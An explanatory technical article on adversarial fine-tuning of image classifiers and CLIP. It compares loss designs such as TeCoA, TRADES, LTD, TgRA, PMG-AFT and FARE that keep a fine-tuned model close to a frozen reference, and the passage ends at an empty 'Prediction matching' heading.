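# Fine-tuning for adversarial robustness while staying close to a frozen reference model

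## What problem does a frozen reference model solve?

Adversarial fine-tuning further trains a neural network to resist small, malicious changes to its input. This usually reduces the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its ability on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. A frozen reference model is a copy of the original network whose weights stay fixed during this training. Its outputs serve as a target for the network being fine-tuned. Most of the research concerns image classifiers and CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

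### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the name "adversarial examples" to images with an imperceptible, non-random change that alters a network's prediction. A classifier may correctly label a photograph "panda" but mislabel the altered copy, even though the two pictures look identical to a person (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026). Szegedy's group also found that other networks, including ones trained on different data, often misclassify the same altered image, which makes it hard to attribute the errors to a quirk in one set of weights.

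*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how such tiny changes can matter, using a model that computes a weighted sum of its *n* inputs. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the size of the image, even if the change to each pixel stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a shift of 1/255 in each moves the sum by about 590 times the average weight. Random noise changes the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel. Training on random noise also gave little protection in the paper's experiments. A network trained on randomly perturbed digits got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong, compared with 17.9% for one trained on attacked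 digits.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 permits a change of one unit. Work on CLIP mostly uses budgets between 1/255 and 4/255.

Within that budget, the usual way to find a damaging change is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs access to the network's weights and a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. The attack runs as follows:

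1. Start from the original image, usually with a small random change inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, its sign tells whether a higher or lower value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge (the "projection"), then return to the second step.

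In symbols, with *x* for the image, *y* for its correct label, θ for the weights, α for the step size and Π for the projection:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\right)$$

"PGD-10" means ten rounds of this.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. The attack must be stated because PGD can miss a damaging change, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third (FAB) is another gradient-based method, and the last (Square Attack)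 uses no gradients.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the change δ, within the budget, that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, PGD generates attacked versions against the current network, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to classify them correctly. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025),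 robust fine-tuning with ten attack steps takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry's group reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training. Adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy to 87.3% but gave 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. This was a large gain in robustness, although the network still misclassified more than half the attacked images. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. The drop in clean accuracy recurs throughout this literature, and there are several theories of why it happens. Even so, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes adversarial training as a widely adopted defence.

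### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Fine-tuning can damage many more abilities in CLIP than in a CIFAR-10 classifier, which only sorts images into ten classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (an "embedding") in the same space. For each large batch of pairs, training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lower the similarity between that image and the other texts. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

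This gives a classifier for almost any list of classes without further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder embeds the sentences. The image encoder embeds the picture. CLIP's answer is the class whose sentence lies closest in angle. For probabilities, one divides the similarities by a constant τ, the temperature, and applies the softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to one:

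$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f(x), g(t_k))/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(f(x), g(t_j))/\tau\right)}$$

Here *f* is the image encoder, *g* is the text encoder and *t<sub>k</sub>* is the sentence for class *k*. Zero-shot testing uses a dataset or class list that played no part in training for the task. Radford's group reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

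PGD works on CLIP as it does on an ordinary classifier, with −log *p<sub>y</sub>* as the loss. The obvious defence is to fine-tune the image encoder on attacked images, but a change that helps with one list of classes can make the encoder worse for another, because every zero-shot classifier built on CLIP depends on where the encoder places images relative to texts.

### Why fine-tuning erases earlier abilities

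Fine-tuning continues training a network from its existing weights, usually on a much smaller dataset. The loss measures errors only on that dataset, but the same weights also support the network's other abilities. An update can therefore damage those abilities without raising the loss.

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, measured the damage that fine-tuning does to CLIP, with no attacks involved. They fine-tuned it on ten datasets in turn and tested its performance on others with a linear probe, a simple new classifier fitted on top of the encoder's embeddings. This shows whether the embeddings still contain the information needed for classification, even if they no longer line up with the text encoder. After ordinary fine-tuning on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy on that task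 was 97.3%, but accuracy on eight other datasets had dropped by 11.1 points on average. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which is far more varied, lowered accuracy elsewhere by only about 1.3 points.

They then added penalties for moving away from the original model. Penalizing the distance between old and new weights cut the SVHN loss from 11.1 points to 2.8. Penalizing the distance between old and new internal features cut it to 0.7, while accuracy on SVHN itself stayed at 97.0%. It makes sense that the feature penalty worked better, since the goal is to preserve the model's behaviour, and two networks with quite different weights can compute nearly the same thing.

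Where the behaviour takes the form of probabilities, the usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same options it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P* from *Q* is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose *P* gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, while *Q* gives each 50%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives about 0.51, so the order matters.

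There is some evidence that KL divergence from the original model tracks forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In their language-model experiments, the figure was 71%. Many different labellings solve the digit task perfectly, so to go beyond correlation, they also trained a network on the labelling closest in KL to the original network. This produced the least forgetting of any method they tried.

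The rule linking divergence to forgetting may not be general. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. More divergence went with more forgetting after training on one dataset, but the relation was often negative after training on another. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so the results are weak grounds for rejecting the rule, but they do justify caution in relying on it.

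### The case of TeCoA

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, were the first to fine-tune CLIP for robustness that carries over to new datasets. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), applies adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The text encoder stays fixed and supplies one embedding per class. PGD alters each training image to lower the probability of its correct class, and training then adjusts the image encoder to raise that probability. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA originally used two PGD steps with a perturbation limit of 1/255 for ten passes through the data. The loss requires labels and has no term comparing the model with the original CLIP. Mao and colleagues reported that robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet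 and 15 zero-shot datasets.

A later replication shows what this does to clean accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, ran TeCoA as a baseline for PMG-AFT, their own method with a frozen reference. They fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and tested on it and 15 other datasets. The averages over all 16, with PGD-10 at 1/255 as the attack, were:

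| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.76% | 13.79% |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |

On average, TeCoA raised robust accuracy by 9.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. The robustness gain is much smaller than Mao's group reported, perhaps in part because they trained on the full ImageNet. Results also varied widely by dataset. Robust accuracy rose from 9.0% to 28.1% on Oxford Pets but slipped from 42.2% to 40.8% on CIFAR-10. The worst clean result was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten classes, where accuracy fell from 50.8% to 18.9%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

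*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traces such losses to the fixed list of class texts in TeCoA's training objective. Training pulls images towards the right text on that list and away from the wrong ones. The objective doesn't depend on where images end up relative to any other text, such as the name of a type of land use, so the encoder can distort those relations without penalty.

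Forgetting probably doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, though. TeCoA also lowered clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, from 56.0% to 48.8%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 58.6%. A model is unlikely to forget the dataset it is training on, so some of the 13 points seem to come from the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy that Mądry's group had already seen on CIFAR-10. It is less clear how much of that loss a reference model could recover.

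Wang's group also measured how far the weights moved from those of the original CLIP during training. The distance grew steadily under both kinds of fine-tuning, and it grew more under adversarial fine-tuning. They interpret this as overfitting, because the network has to move further from its starting point to classify attacked images, which lie far from anything in ordinary data. The measurement is consistent with the accuracy figures, but it cannot establish the cause by itself, because the distance between two models' weights is only a rough guide to how differently they behave.

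The remedy is to run a frozen copy of the original network alongside the one in training. The loss then includes a penalty that grows as their outputs diverge.

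## How does the loss work?

A training step can produce four outputs for a loss to compare. The fine-tuned model gives one set of class probabilities for the clean image *x* and another for the attacked image *x′*, written *p*(*x*) and *p*(*x′*). The frozen reference can process the same two images, giving *q*(*x*) and *q*(*x′*). Labelled data also supply the correct class *y*. Most losses in this literature are weighted sums of a few comparisons among these:

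$$L = \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(y,\,p)}_{\text{label term}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{D(q,\,p)}_{\text{reference term}} + \beta\,\underbrace{D(p(x),\,p(x'))}_{\text{self-consistency term}}$$

CE is cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is −log *p<sub>y</sub>*. *D* measures difference, usually with KL divergence, although some methods compare embedding vectors instead. The label and reference terms can apply to the clean image, the attacked image or both. Many methods leave out one of the three terms.

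### TRADES

A network gets an attacked image wrong for one of two reasons. Either it already misclassified the clean image, or it classified the clean image correctly but so close to the boundary between two classes that a change within the budget carries the image across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into these two parts and built a loss with a term for each. They called it TRADES:

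$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\,p(x)) + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

The maximum runs over all images *x′* within the perturbation budget of *x*. The first term is the ordinary training loss on clean images. The second, the self-consistency term, penalises changes in the model's output under attack, which moves the decision boundary away from the images. Papers differ on which distribution comes first in the divergence, and Zhang's group allow either order.

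The attack inside this loss doesn't need the label, since PGD searches for an image whose output is far from the clean image's output. PGD can't start from the clean image itself, because the two outputs are equal there. The divergence is then at its minimum, and its zero gradient gives PGD no direction to step in. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the clean image before the first step.

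On CIFAR-10 with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255. In the same comparison, Mądry's adversarially trained network reached 87.3% and 47.0%. TRADES was therefore 2.4 points less accurate on clean images but 9.6 points more accurate under attack.

However, a network that gives the same output for every image satisfies the self-consistency term perfectly, and only the label term discourages this solution. Zhang's group illustrate the problem with inputs on a line, where the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move each input by ε can make it fail every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As β grows, the best solution to the TRADES loss in this example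 moves towards the constant classifier.

### Where the reference term comes from

Reference terms began as a way to compress models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a large network's probabilities. These soft targets hold more information than a label because they show which wrong classes the large network gives higher probabilities. To make the small probabilities count for more, they divided the logits (the network's raw scores) by a temperature *T* before applying the softmax. At *T* = 2, the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) flattens to about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). They combined the distillation loss with an ordinary label loss, multiplying the distillation part by *T*² because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/*T*².

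In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used distillation to reduce forgetting when teaching an existing classifier new classes without its original training data. Before training, they ran the original network on the new task's images and recorded its probabilities for the old classes. The loss combined a label term for the new classes with a distillation term, at *T* = 2, that penalised departures from the recorded outputs. The original network therefore already served as a frozen reference, although no attack was involved. The new images may represent the old task poorly, but Li and Hoiem found that matching outputs on them still preserved much of the old ability. They also found that the exact measure of similarity mattered little, although it makes a large difference in robust training of CLIP.

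*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) later used the same idea to keep a network robust during fine-tuning. The network was already robust on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, and was fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images. The loss penalised the distance between its internal features and those of a frozen copy of the original network. With a negligible penalty, clean accuracy reached 89.1% but accuracy under PGD fell to 0.6%. With a much larger penalty, clean accuracy was 79.4% and accuracy under PGD was 17.6%. Freezing all the features and training only a new final layer gave 72.1% and 17.7%. The larger penalty therefore kept the robustness of the frozen features and added about seven points of clean accuracy, without adversarial training on the new task.

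A reference term preserves whatever the reference does well. Shafahi's reference was robust, so the term preserved robustness. Most later methods preserve accuracy by using a reference that is accurate but fragile, so the robustness has to come from the attacked images.

### Replacing the label with the reference

*LTD* (low-temperature distillation; Chen and Lee, 2021) kept the structure of TRADES but replaced the label with the output of a normally trained, non-robust network. Chen and Lee argue that labels misdescribe ambiguous images. For instance, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and many of its photographs contain several objects. A label that puts all the probability on one class forces the network to make distinctions that the image doesn't support.

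The first term is the cross-entropy between the reference's softened probabilities and the fine-tuned model's output on the clean image. It differs from the KL divergence only by the entropy of the reference's output, which is constant because the reference is frozen, so minimising one also minimises the other. The self-consistency term is unchanged, and the attack still uses the true label.

On CIFAR-10, this change raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 55.1% and clean accuracy by about a percentage point. The gain was small but didn't depend on a precise temperature, since every setting from 1 to 10 beat plain TRADES under attack. Higher temperatures made the model much less robust. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 43.9% at *T* = 12 and to zero at *T* = 15, where clean accuracy rose to 94.7%.

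Chen and Lee attribute this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer point PGD toward damaging changes even though such changes still exist. Their high-temperature networks withstood almost every attack during training but none in the AutoAttack evaluation. Defensive distillation, an older method, has the same weakness because it trains the network at a high temperature *T* and then uses it at a temperature of 1, which makes the logits effectively *T* times larger and the gradients close to zero. LTD avoids this particular cause of masking by softening only the reference's output and leaving the fine-tuned model's temperature unchanged.

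LTD still needs labels for its attack. In *Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training*, presented in February 2026, Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo combine LTD's reference term with the label-free attack of TRADES. They call the result TRADES-U, for "unsupervised":

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

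No label appears anywhere, so this loss can train on any collection of images. It serves as the baseline for their own method.

### Anchoring the attacked output as well

In TRADES-U, the target for the attacked output is the fine-tuned model's own clean output, which changes throughout training. Bianchettin and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable, particularly when the images differ from the data on which the reference was trained. Their method, TgRA (teacher-guided robust adaptation), uses the reference's clean output as the target in both terms:

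$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images *x* and run the frozen reference on them to get *q*(*x*).
2. Run PGD from a slightly noisy copy of each image to find an *x′* that makes *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x′*)) as large as possible. Bianchettin's group use five steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
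3. Run the fine-tuned model on *x* and *x′*, and compute the two terms of the loss.
4. Update the fine-tuned model's weights to lower the loss, leaving the reference unchanged.

TRADES-U replaces *q*(*x*) with *p*(*x*) in step 2 and in the second term of the loss. TRADES makes the same changes and also replaces *q*(*x*) with the label in the first term, so it needs no reference model.

If the fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of the reference, then *p*(*x*) equals *q*(*x*), and the two label-free losses have the same value on the first batch but different gradients. An update can shrink the second term of TRADES-U by moving the attacked output towards the clean one or by moving the clean output towards the attacked one, which damages clean accuracy. The second term of TgRA doesn't include the clean output, so changing that output doesn't directly reduce the term.

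### A worked example

Invented numbers for one image with three possible classes show the size of this effect. Suppose the reference gives the clean image probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the first class correct. The fine-tuned model gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on the attacked one, so the attack succeeds. With β = 6 and natural logarithms, the losses are:

| Fine-tuned model | TRADES-U | TgRA |
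|---|---|---|
| The model described above | 0.027 + 6 × 0.208 ≈ 1.27 | 0.027 + 6 × 0.373 ≈ 2.27 |
| Always outputs (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.297 + 6 × 0 ≈ 0.30 | 0.297 + 6 × 0.297 ≈ 2.08 |
| Matches the reference's clean output, even under attack | 0 | 0 |

The TRADES-U and TgRA losses are both lowest for a model that is accurate and robust. But such a model is hard to reach, and training proceeds by small improvements. Predicting (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) cuts the loss by 77% under TRADES-U, compared with 8% under TgRA.

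Raising β widens the gap. A constant output's TRADES-U loss doesn't depend on β, because the self-consistency term is zero, but its TgRA loss is proportional to 1 + β. At β = 12, the model in the example has a TRADES-U loss of 2.52, compared with 0.30 for the constant output. The corresponding TgRA losses are 4.51 and 3.86.

In TRADES-U at β = 6, the gradient from the reference term pushes the clean logit of the correct class up with a strength of 0.10, while the gradient from the self-consistency term pushes it down with a strength of 1.75. Together they lower that logit, which makes the model less confident in a correct answer. In TgRA, only the upward push of 0.10 remains, and the second term acts entirely on the attacked output.

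This example is an illustration, not a prediction of what a network will do, because all images share the same weights and no constant output fits a whole dataset well. With ten balanced classes and a very confident reference, predicting 10% for every class would give a loss of about 2.3 per image under TRADES-U and 16 under TgRA at β = 6. TRADES-U should therefore lose clean accuracy as β rises, though it won't necessarily collapse.

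### The test on CIFAR-10

Bianchettin's group tested this with a classifier pretrained on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned it for 30 epochs (passes through the data) without labels, on the original images and on versions with added noise, blur and colour changes at two levels of severity. Each test used images with the same corruption as the training set. They attacked the classifier with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

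| Images | β | TgRA clean | TgRA under PGD | TRADES-U clean | TRADES-U under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 88.22% | 46.39% | 79.06% | 45.50% |
| Original | 12 | 87.89% | 47.47% | 66.65% | 39.32% |
| Mild corruption | 6 | 78.19% | 40.23% | 71.66% | 36.02% |
| Mild corruption | 12 | 77.50% | 41.13% | 61.92% | 34.94% |
| Stronger corruption | 6 | 64.19% | 33.18% | 56.64% | 26.74% |
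| Stronger corruption | 12 | 63.16% | 34.18% | 46.70% | 23.28% |

On the original images at β = 6, TgRA and TRADES-U are almost equally robust, but TgRA's clean accuracy is nine points higher. Doubling β barely affects TgRA. In TRADES-U, the extra weight on self-consistency lowers clean accuracy by another 12 points and also lowers robust accuracy. This fits the argument about constant answers, as do the training curves, where clean accuracy under TRADES-U drops in the first few epochs and never fully recovers. TRADES, which has labels, shows a similar early drop.

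TgRA is also four to eleven points more robust on corrupted images. Its clean accuracy still falls as the corruption gets more severe, which is to be expected because its only teacher, the reference model, makes more mistakes on such images. When the reference mislabels an image, TgRA trains the model to repeat that mistake, even under adversarial perturbation.

Better targets from the reference model may improve accuracy. In a further experiment, the fine-tuned model received corrupted images while the reference received the clean originals. At β = 6, TgRA's clean accuracy on strongly corrupted images rose from 64.2% to 72.7%. The training set for this experiment also included clean images, so the change in the reference's input may not account for the whole gain.

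Bianchettin and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress, so the results are preliminary. They cover one dataset of small images, and the tables don't show how much the figures vary between training runs. The paper has no AutoAttack evaluation, but it does include Square Attack, the gradient-free attack from that set, which left TgRA with 53% to 54% accuracy on the original images. That is higher than its accuracy under PGD, whereas a network with masked gradients would tend to have lower accuracy under Square Attack than under PGD. Still, the results are better evidence that TgRA beats TRADES-U than that it beats the best alternatives.

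### Earlier evidence for anchoring both outputs

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues used the idea behind TgRA before it had that name, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), as part of a method called robust self-training. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and froze it. They then trained a robust network on the labelled images with TRADES and on 500,000 extra unlabelled images. For the unlabelled images, the loss tied the robust network's outputs on both the clean and the attacked image to the frozen classifier's output on the clean image.

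This network reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 63.1% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 84.0% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Another group's method, which used the same extra images for self-consistency alone, reached 83.2% and 56.5%. The half a million extra images therefore improved robustness only slightly and clean accuracy not at all until a reference supplied targets for them. Ordinary training gives 95.2% clean accuracy, so the reference recovered only part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

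Raghunathan and colleagues also offer a theory of why this works. A robust model must satisfy extra constraints, and even true constraints can make a model worse when data are limited. Their example is a linear model. Suppose, for illustration, that the true weights are (1, 0) and the training data don't constrain either weight. Ordinary training picks the smallest weights that fit, (0, 0). Suppose also that typical inputs have nine times as much variance along the second direction as along the first. The error of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) is then (*w*₁ − 1)² + 9*w*₂², which is 1 for the ordinary model.

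If we now add the true constraint that the weights sum to 1, the smallest weights that satisfy it are (0.5, 0.5), and their error is 2.5. The model becomes less accurate even though the constraint is correct, because it divides the weight equally between a direction that barely affects the error and one that affects it a lot.

The remedy is to choose, among the weights that satisfy the constraint, those whose *predictions* on typical inputs stay closest to the ordinary model's. Here that means minimising *w*₁² + 9*w*₂², which gives (0.9, 0.1) and an error of only 0.1. Raghunathan's group prove that for linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, this never does worse on clean inputs than the ordinary model. Neural networks don't meet those conditions, but the example gives a reason to penalise changes in predictions rather than changes in weights, since only predictions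 reflect which directions matter for the data.

### A reference that receives the attacked image

PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues for CLIP, has labels available and uses all three kinds of term. Its probabilities come from CLIP's zero-shot classifier over the class texts of the training set:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p(x')\big) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

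The first term is the TeCoA loss, and PGD uses it to generate the attacked images. The second is a reference term and the third a self-consistency term. The default weights are α = β = 1. The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Target for the clean output | Target for the attacked output | What the attack maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | None | Label | Label loss |
| TRADES | Label | Own clean output | Divergence from own clean output |
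| LTD | Reference on the clean image | Own clean output | Label loss |
| TRADES-U | Reference on the clean image | Own clean output | Divergence from own clean output |
| TgRA | Reference on the clean image | Reference on the clean image | Divergence from the reference on the clean image |
| PMG-AFT | None of its own | Label, reference on the attacked image, own clean output | Label loss |

PMG-AFT differs mainly in giving the reference model the attacked image. At the first training step, the fine-tuned model is an exact copy of the reference, so both produce the same output for that image, even if the attack has badly distorted it. The divergence between their outputs is therefore zero, which is its minimum, so the reference term's gradient is also zero. The first update comes entirely from the label and self-consistency terms. The reference term starts to affect training only after the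 model has moved away from the reference. In TgRA, the corresponding term is positive from the first step because it compares an attacked output with a clean one.

PMG-AFT's reference term doesn't train for robustness by itself, because a model that never changed would satisfy it perfectly. It may work against robustness, because the reference is the original CLIP, which is easy to fool. When an attacked image fools the reference too, the reference term pulls the model towards the wrong answer while the label term pulls it towards the right one.

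Wang and colleagues added the terms one at a time, training on TinyImageNet and averaging over 16 datasets. Robust accuracy is under PGD-10 at 1/255:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label term only (TeCoA) | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the reference term | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With the reference and self-consistency terms | 55.72% | 32.04% |

The original CLIP had a clean accuracy of 59.98%, so the reference term recovered 11.3 of the 13 points that TeCoA had lost. It did so even though neither term in that version of the loss involves a clean image. The self-consistency term then raised robustness by 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, much as one would expect from TRADES.

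The label and reference terms conflict on the training dataset, though the averages don't show it. In the supplement by Wang and colleagues, adding the reference term cut robust accuracy on TinyImageNet from 19.3% to 6.6% and raised clean accuracy from 48.8% to 61.1%. The self-consistency term brought robust accuracy back to 14.8%, still below TeCoA's figure. On most of the other datasets the reference term improved robustness, perhaps because overfitting to the training classes had limited TeCoA's gains there.

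The supplement also contains a derivation meant to show that minimising the label and reference terms together maximises the mutual information between the two models' outputs, which is roughly how much one output reveals about the other. The derivation is invalid because one step replaces a cross-entropy with an expression that is valid for joint entropy, a different quantity with the same notation. The support for the reference term therefore comes from the experiments.

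Giving the reference the attacked image also takes more computation. A method that uses only *q*(*x*) can compute the reference's outputs once before training and store them, provided that it doesn't randomly crop or flip the images during training. PMG-AFT has to run the reference on every new attacked image. This and the extra pass over clean images raised the time per epoch to 849 seconds, from 551 for TeCoA. Wang's group didn't report a version whose reference receives the clean image, so it's unclear from their results whether the extra computation is worthwhile. They also didn't report a version with the label and self-consistency terms but no reference, which would have shown how much of the final robustness depends on the reference.

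## Should the two models agree in features or in predictions?

A reference term for CLIP can match either features or predictions. Feature matching penalises the distance between the two models' embedding vectors for an image, while prediction matching penalises the difference between their probabilities over a list of texts. Exact agreement in features is the stronger condition, because it guarantees the same probabilities over every possible list, whereas many different vectors give the same probabilities over any one list. But robust training never achieves exact agreement of either kind, so the choice depends on how much harm the remaining disagreement does.

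### Feature matching

Schlarmann and colleagues use feature matching alone. Their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

where *f* is the image encoder in training and *f*₀ is the frozen original. PGD looks for an attacked image whose embedding lies as far as possible from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image, and the training step then pulls that embedding back. Neither step uses a label or a text, so any collection of images would do. Schlarmann's group chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. Two passes through it, with ten PGD steps per image, took about 0.2% of the compute that went into training CLIP.

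The loss has no separate term for clean images and doesn't need one. The clean image lies inside the attack's range, since a change of zero is within any budget. The maximum is therefore at least as large as the clean image's own drift:

$$\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|_2^2 \le L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x)$$

The triangle inequality also limits the distance between the fine-tuned model's clean and attacked embeddings to twice the square root of the loss. If the loss for an image is 0.04, fine-tuning has moved its clean embedding by at most 0.2, and an attack can move it by at most another 0.4. The loss therefore serves as both a reference term and a self-consistency term. In practice, the bounds are approximate because PGD may miss the true maximum, and they apply only to the training images.

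Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small drift in the embedding means a small change in its similarity to any text *t*:

$$|\cos(f(x), g(t)) - \cos(f_0(x), g(t))| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|f(x)\|_2}\right)\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|_2$$

The proof starts from the fact that cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one. The text vector is the same on both sides, so the change in similarity is its dot product with the difference between the two scaled image vectors. Because the scaled text vector has length one, this dot product can't exceed the length of that difference. Scaling introduces the factor of two because the image vectors may differ in both length and direction, and neither difference can exceed the distance between them.

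For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity to every text changes by at most 0.1, including texts that played no part in training. A change of 0.1 could still easily reorder CLIP's classes. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, found that an image's similarity to its best-matching class text averages 0.29 in the original model, compared with 0.22 for its mean similarity to all the class texts. Drift in real models is also larger than in this example. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, FARE moves the embeddings of clean images from other datasets, scaled to length one, by about 0.4. The theorem explains why very small drift is safe, but not why FARE's accuracy holds up under this much larger drift. Presumably most of the drift is in directions that matter little for telling classes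 apart.

FARE addresses two objections that Schlarmann's group raise against label-based training. The first is that TeCoA fits a single list of class texts, which can distort how images relate to texts outside the list. The second is that TeCoA's loss depends only on cosines, so training could multiply each image's vector by a different positive number without changing the loss. Zero-shot classification would be unaffected, but a language model that takes CLIP's vectors as input receives them without normalising their lengths. Retraining the connection between the two models could correct the lengths, but the distorted relations have no such easy fix. FARE compares the raw vectors, so it penalises both kinds of change.

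The exact measure of distance hardly matters here. In a test on a smaller CLIP model, replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences left average zero-shot clean accuracy at 48.6% and changed robust accuracy at 2/255 from 33.7% to 33.9%.

### Prediction matching

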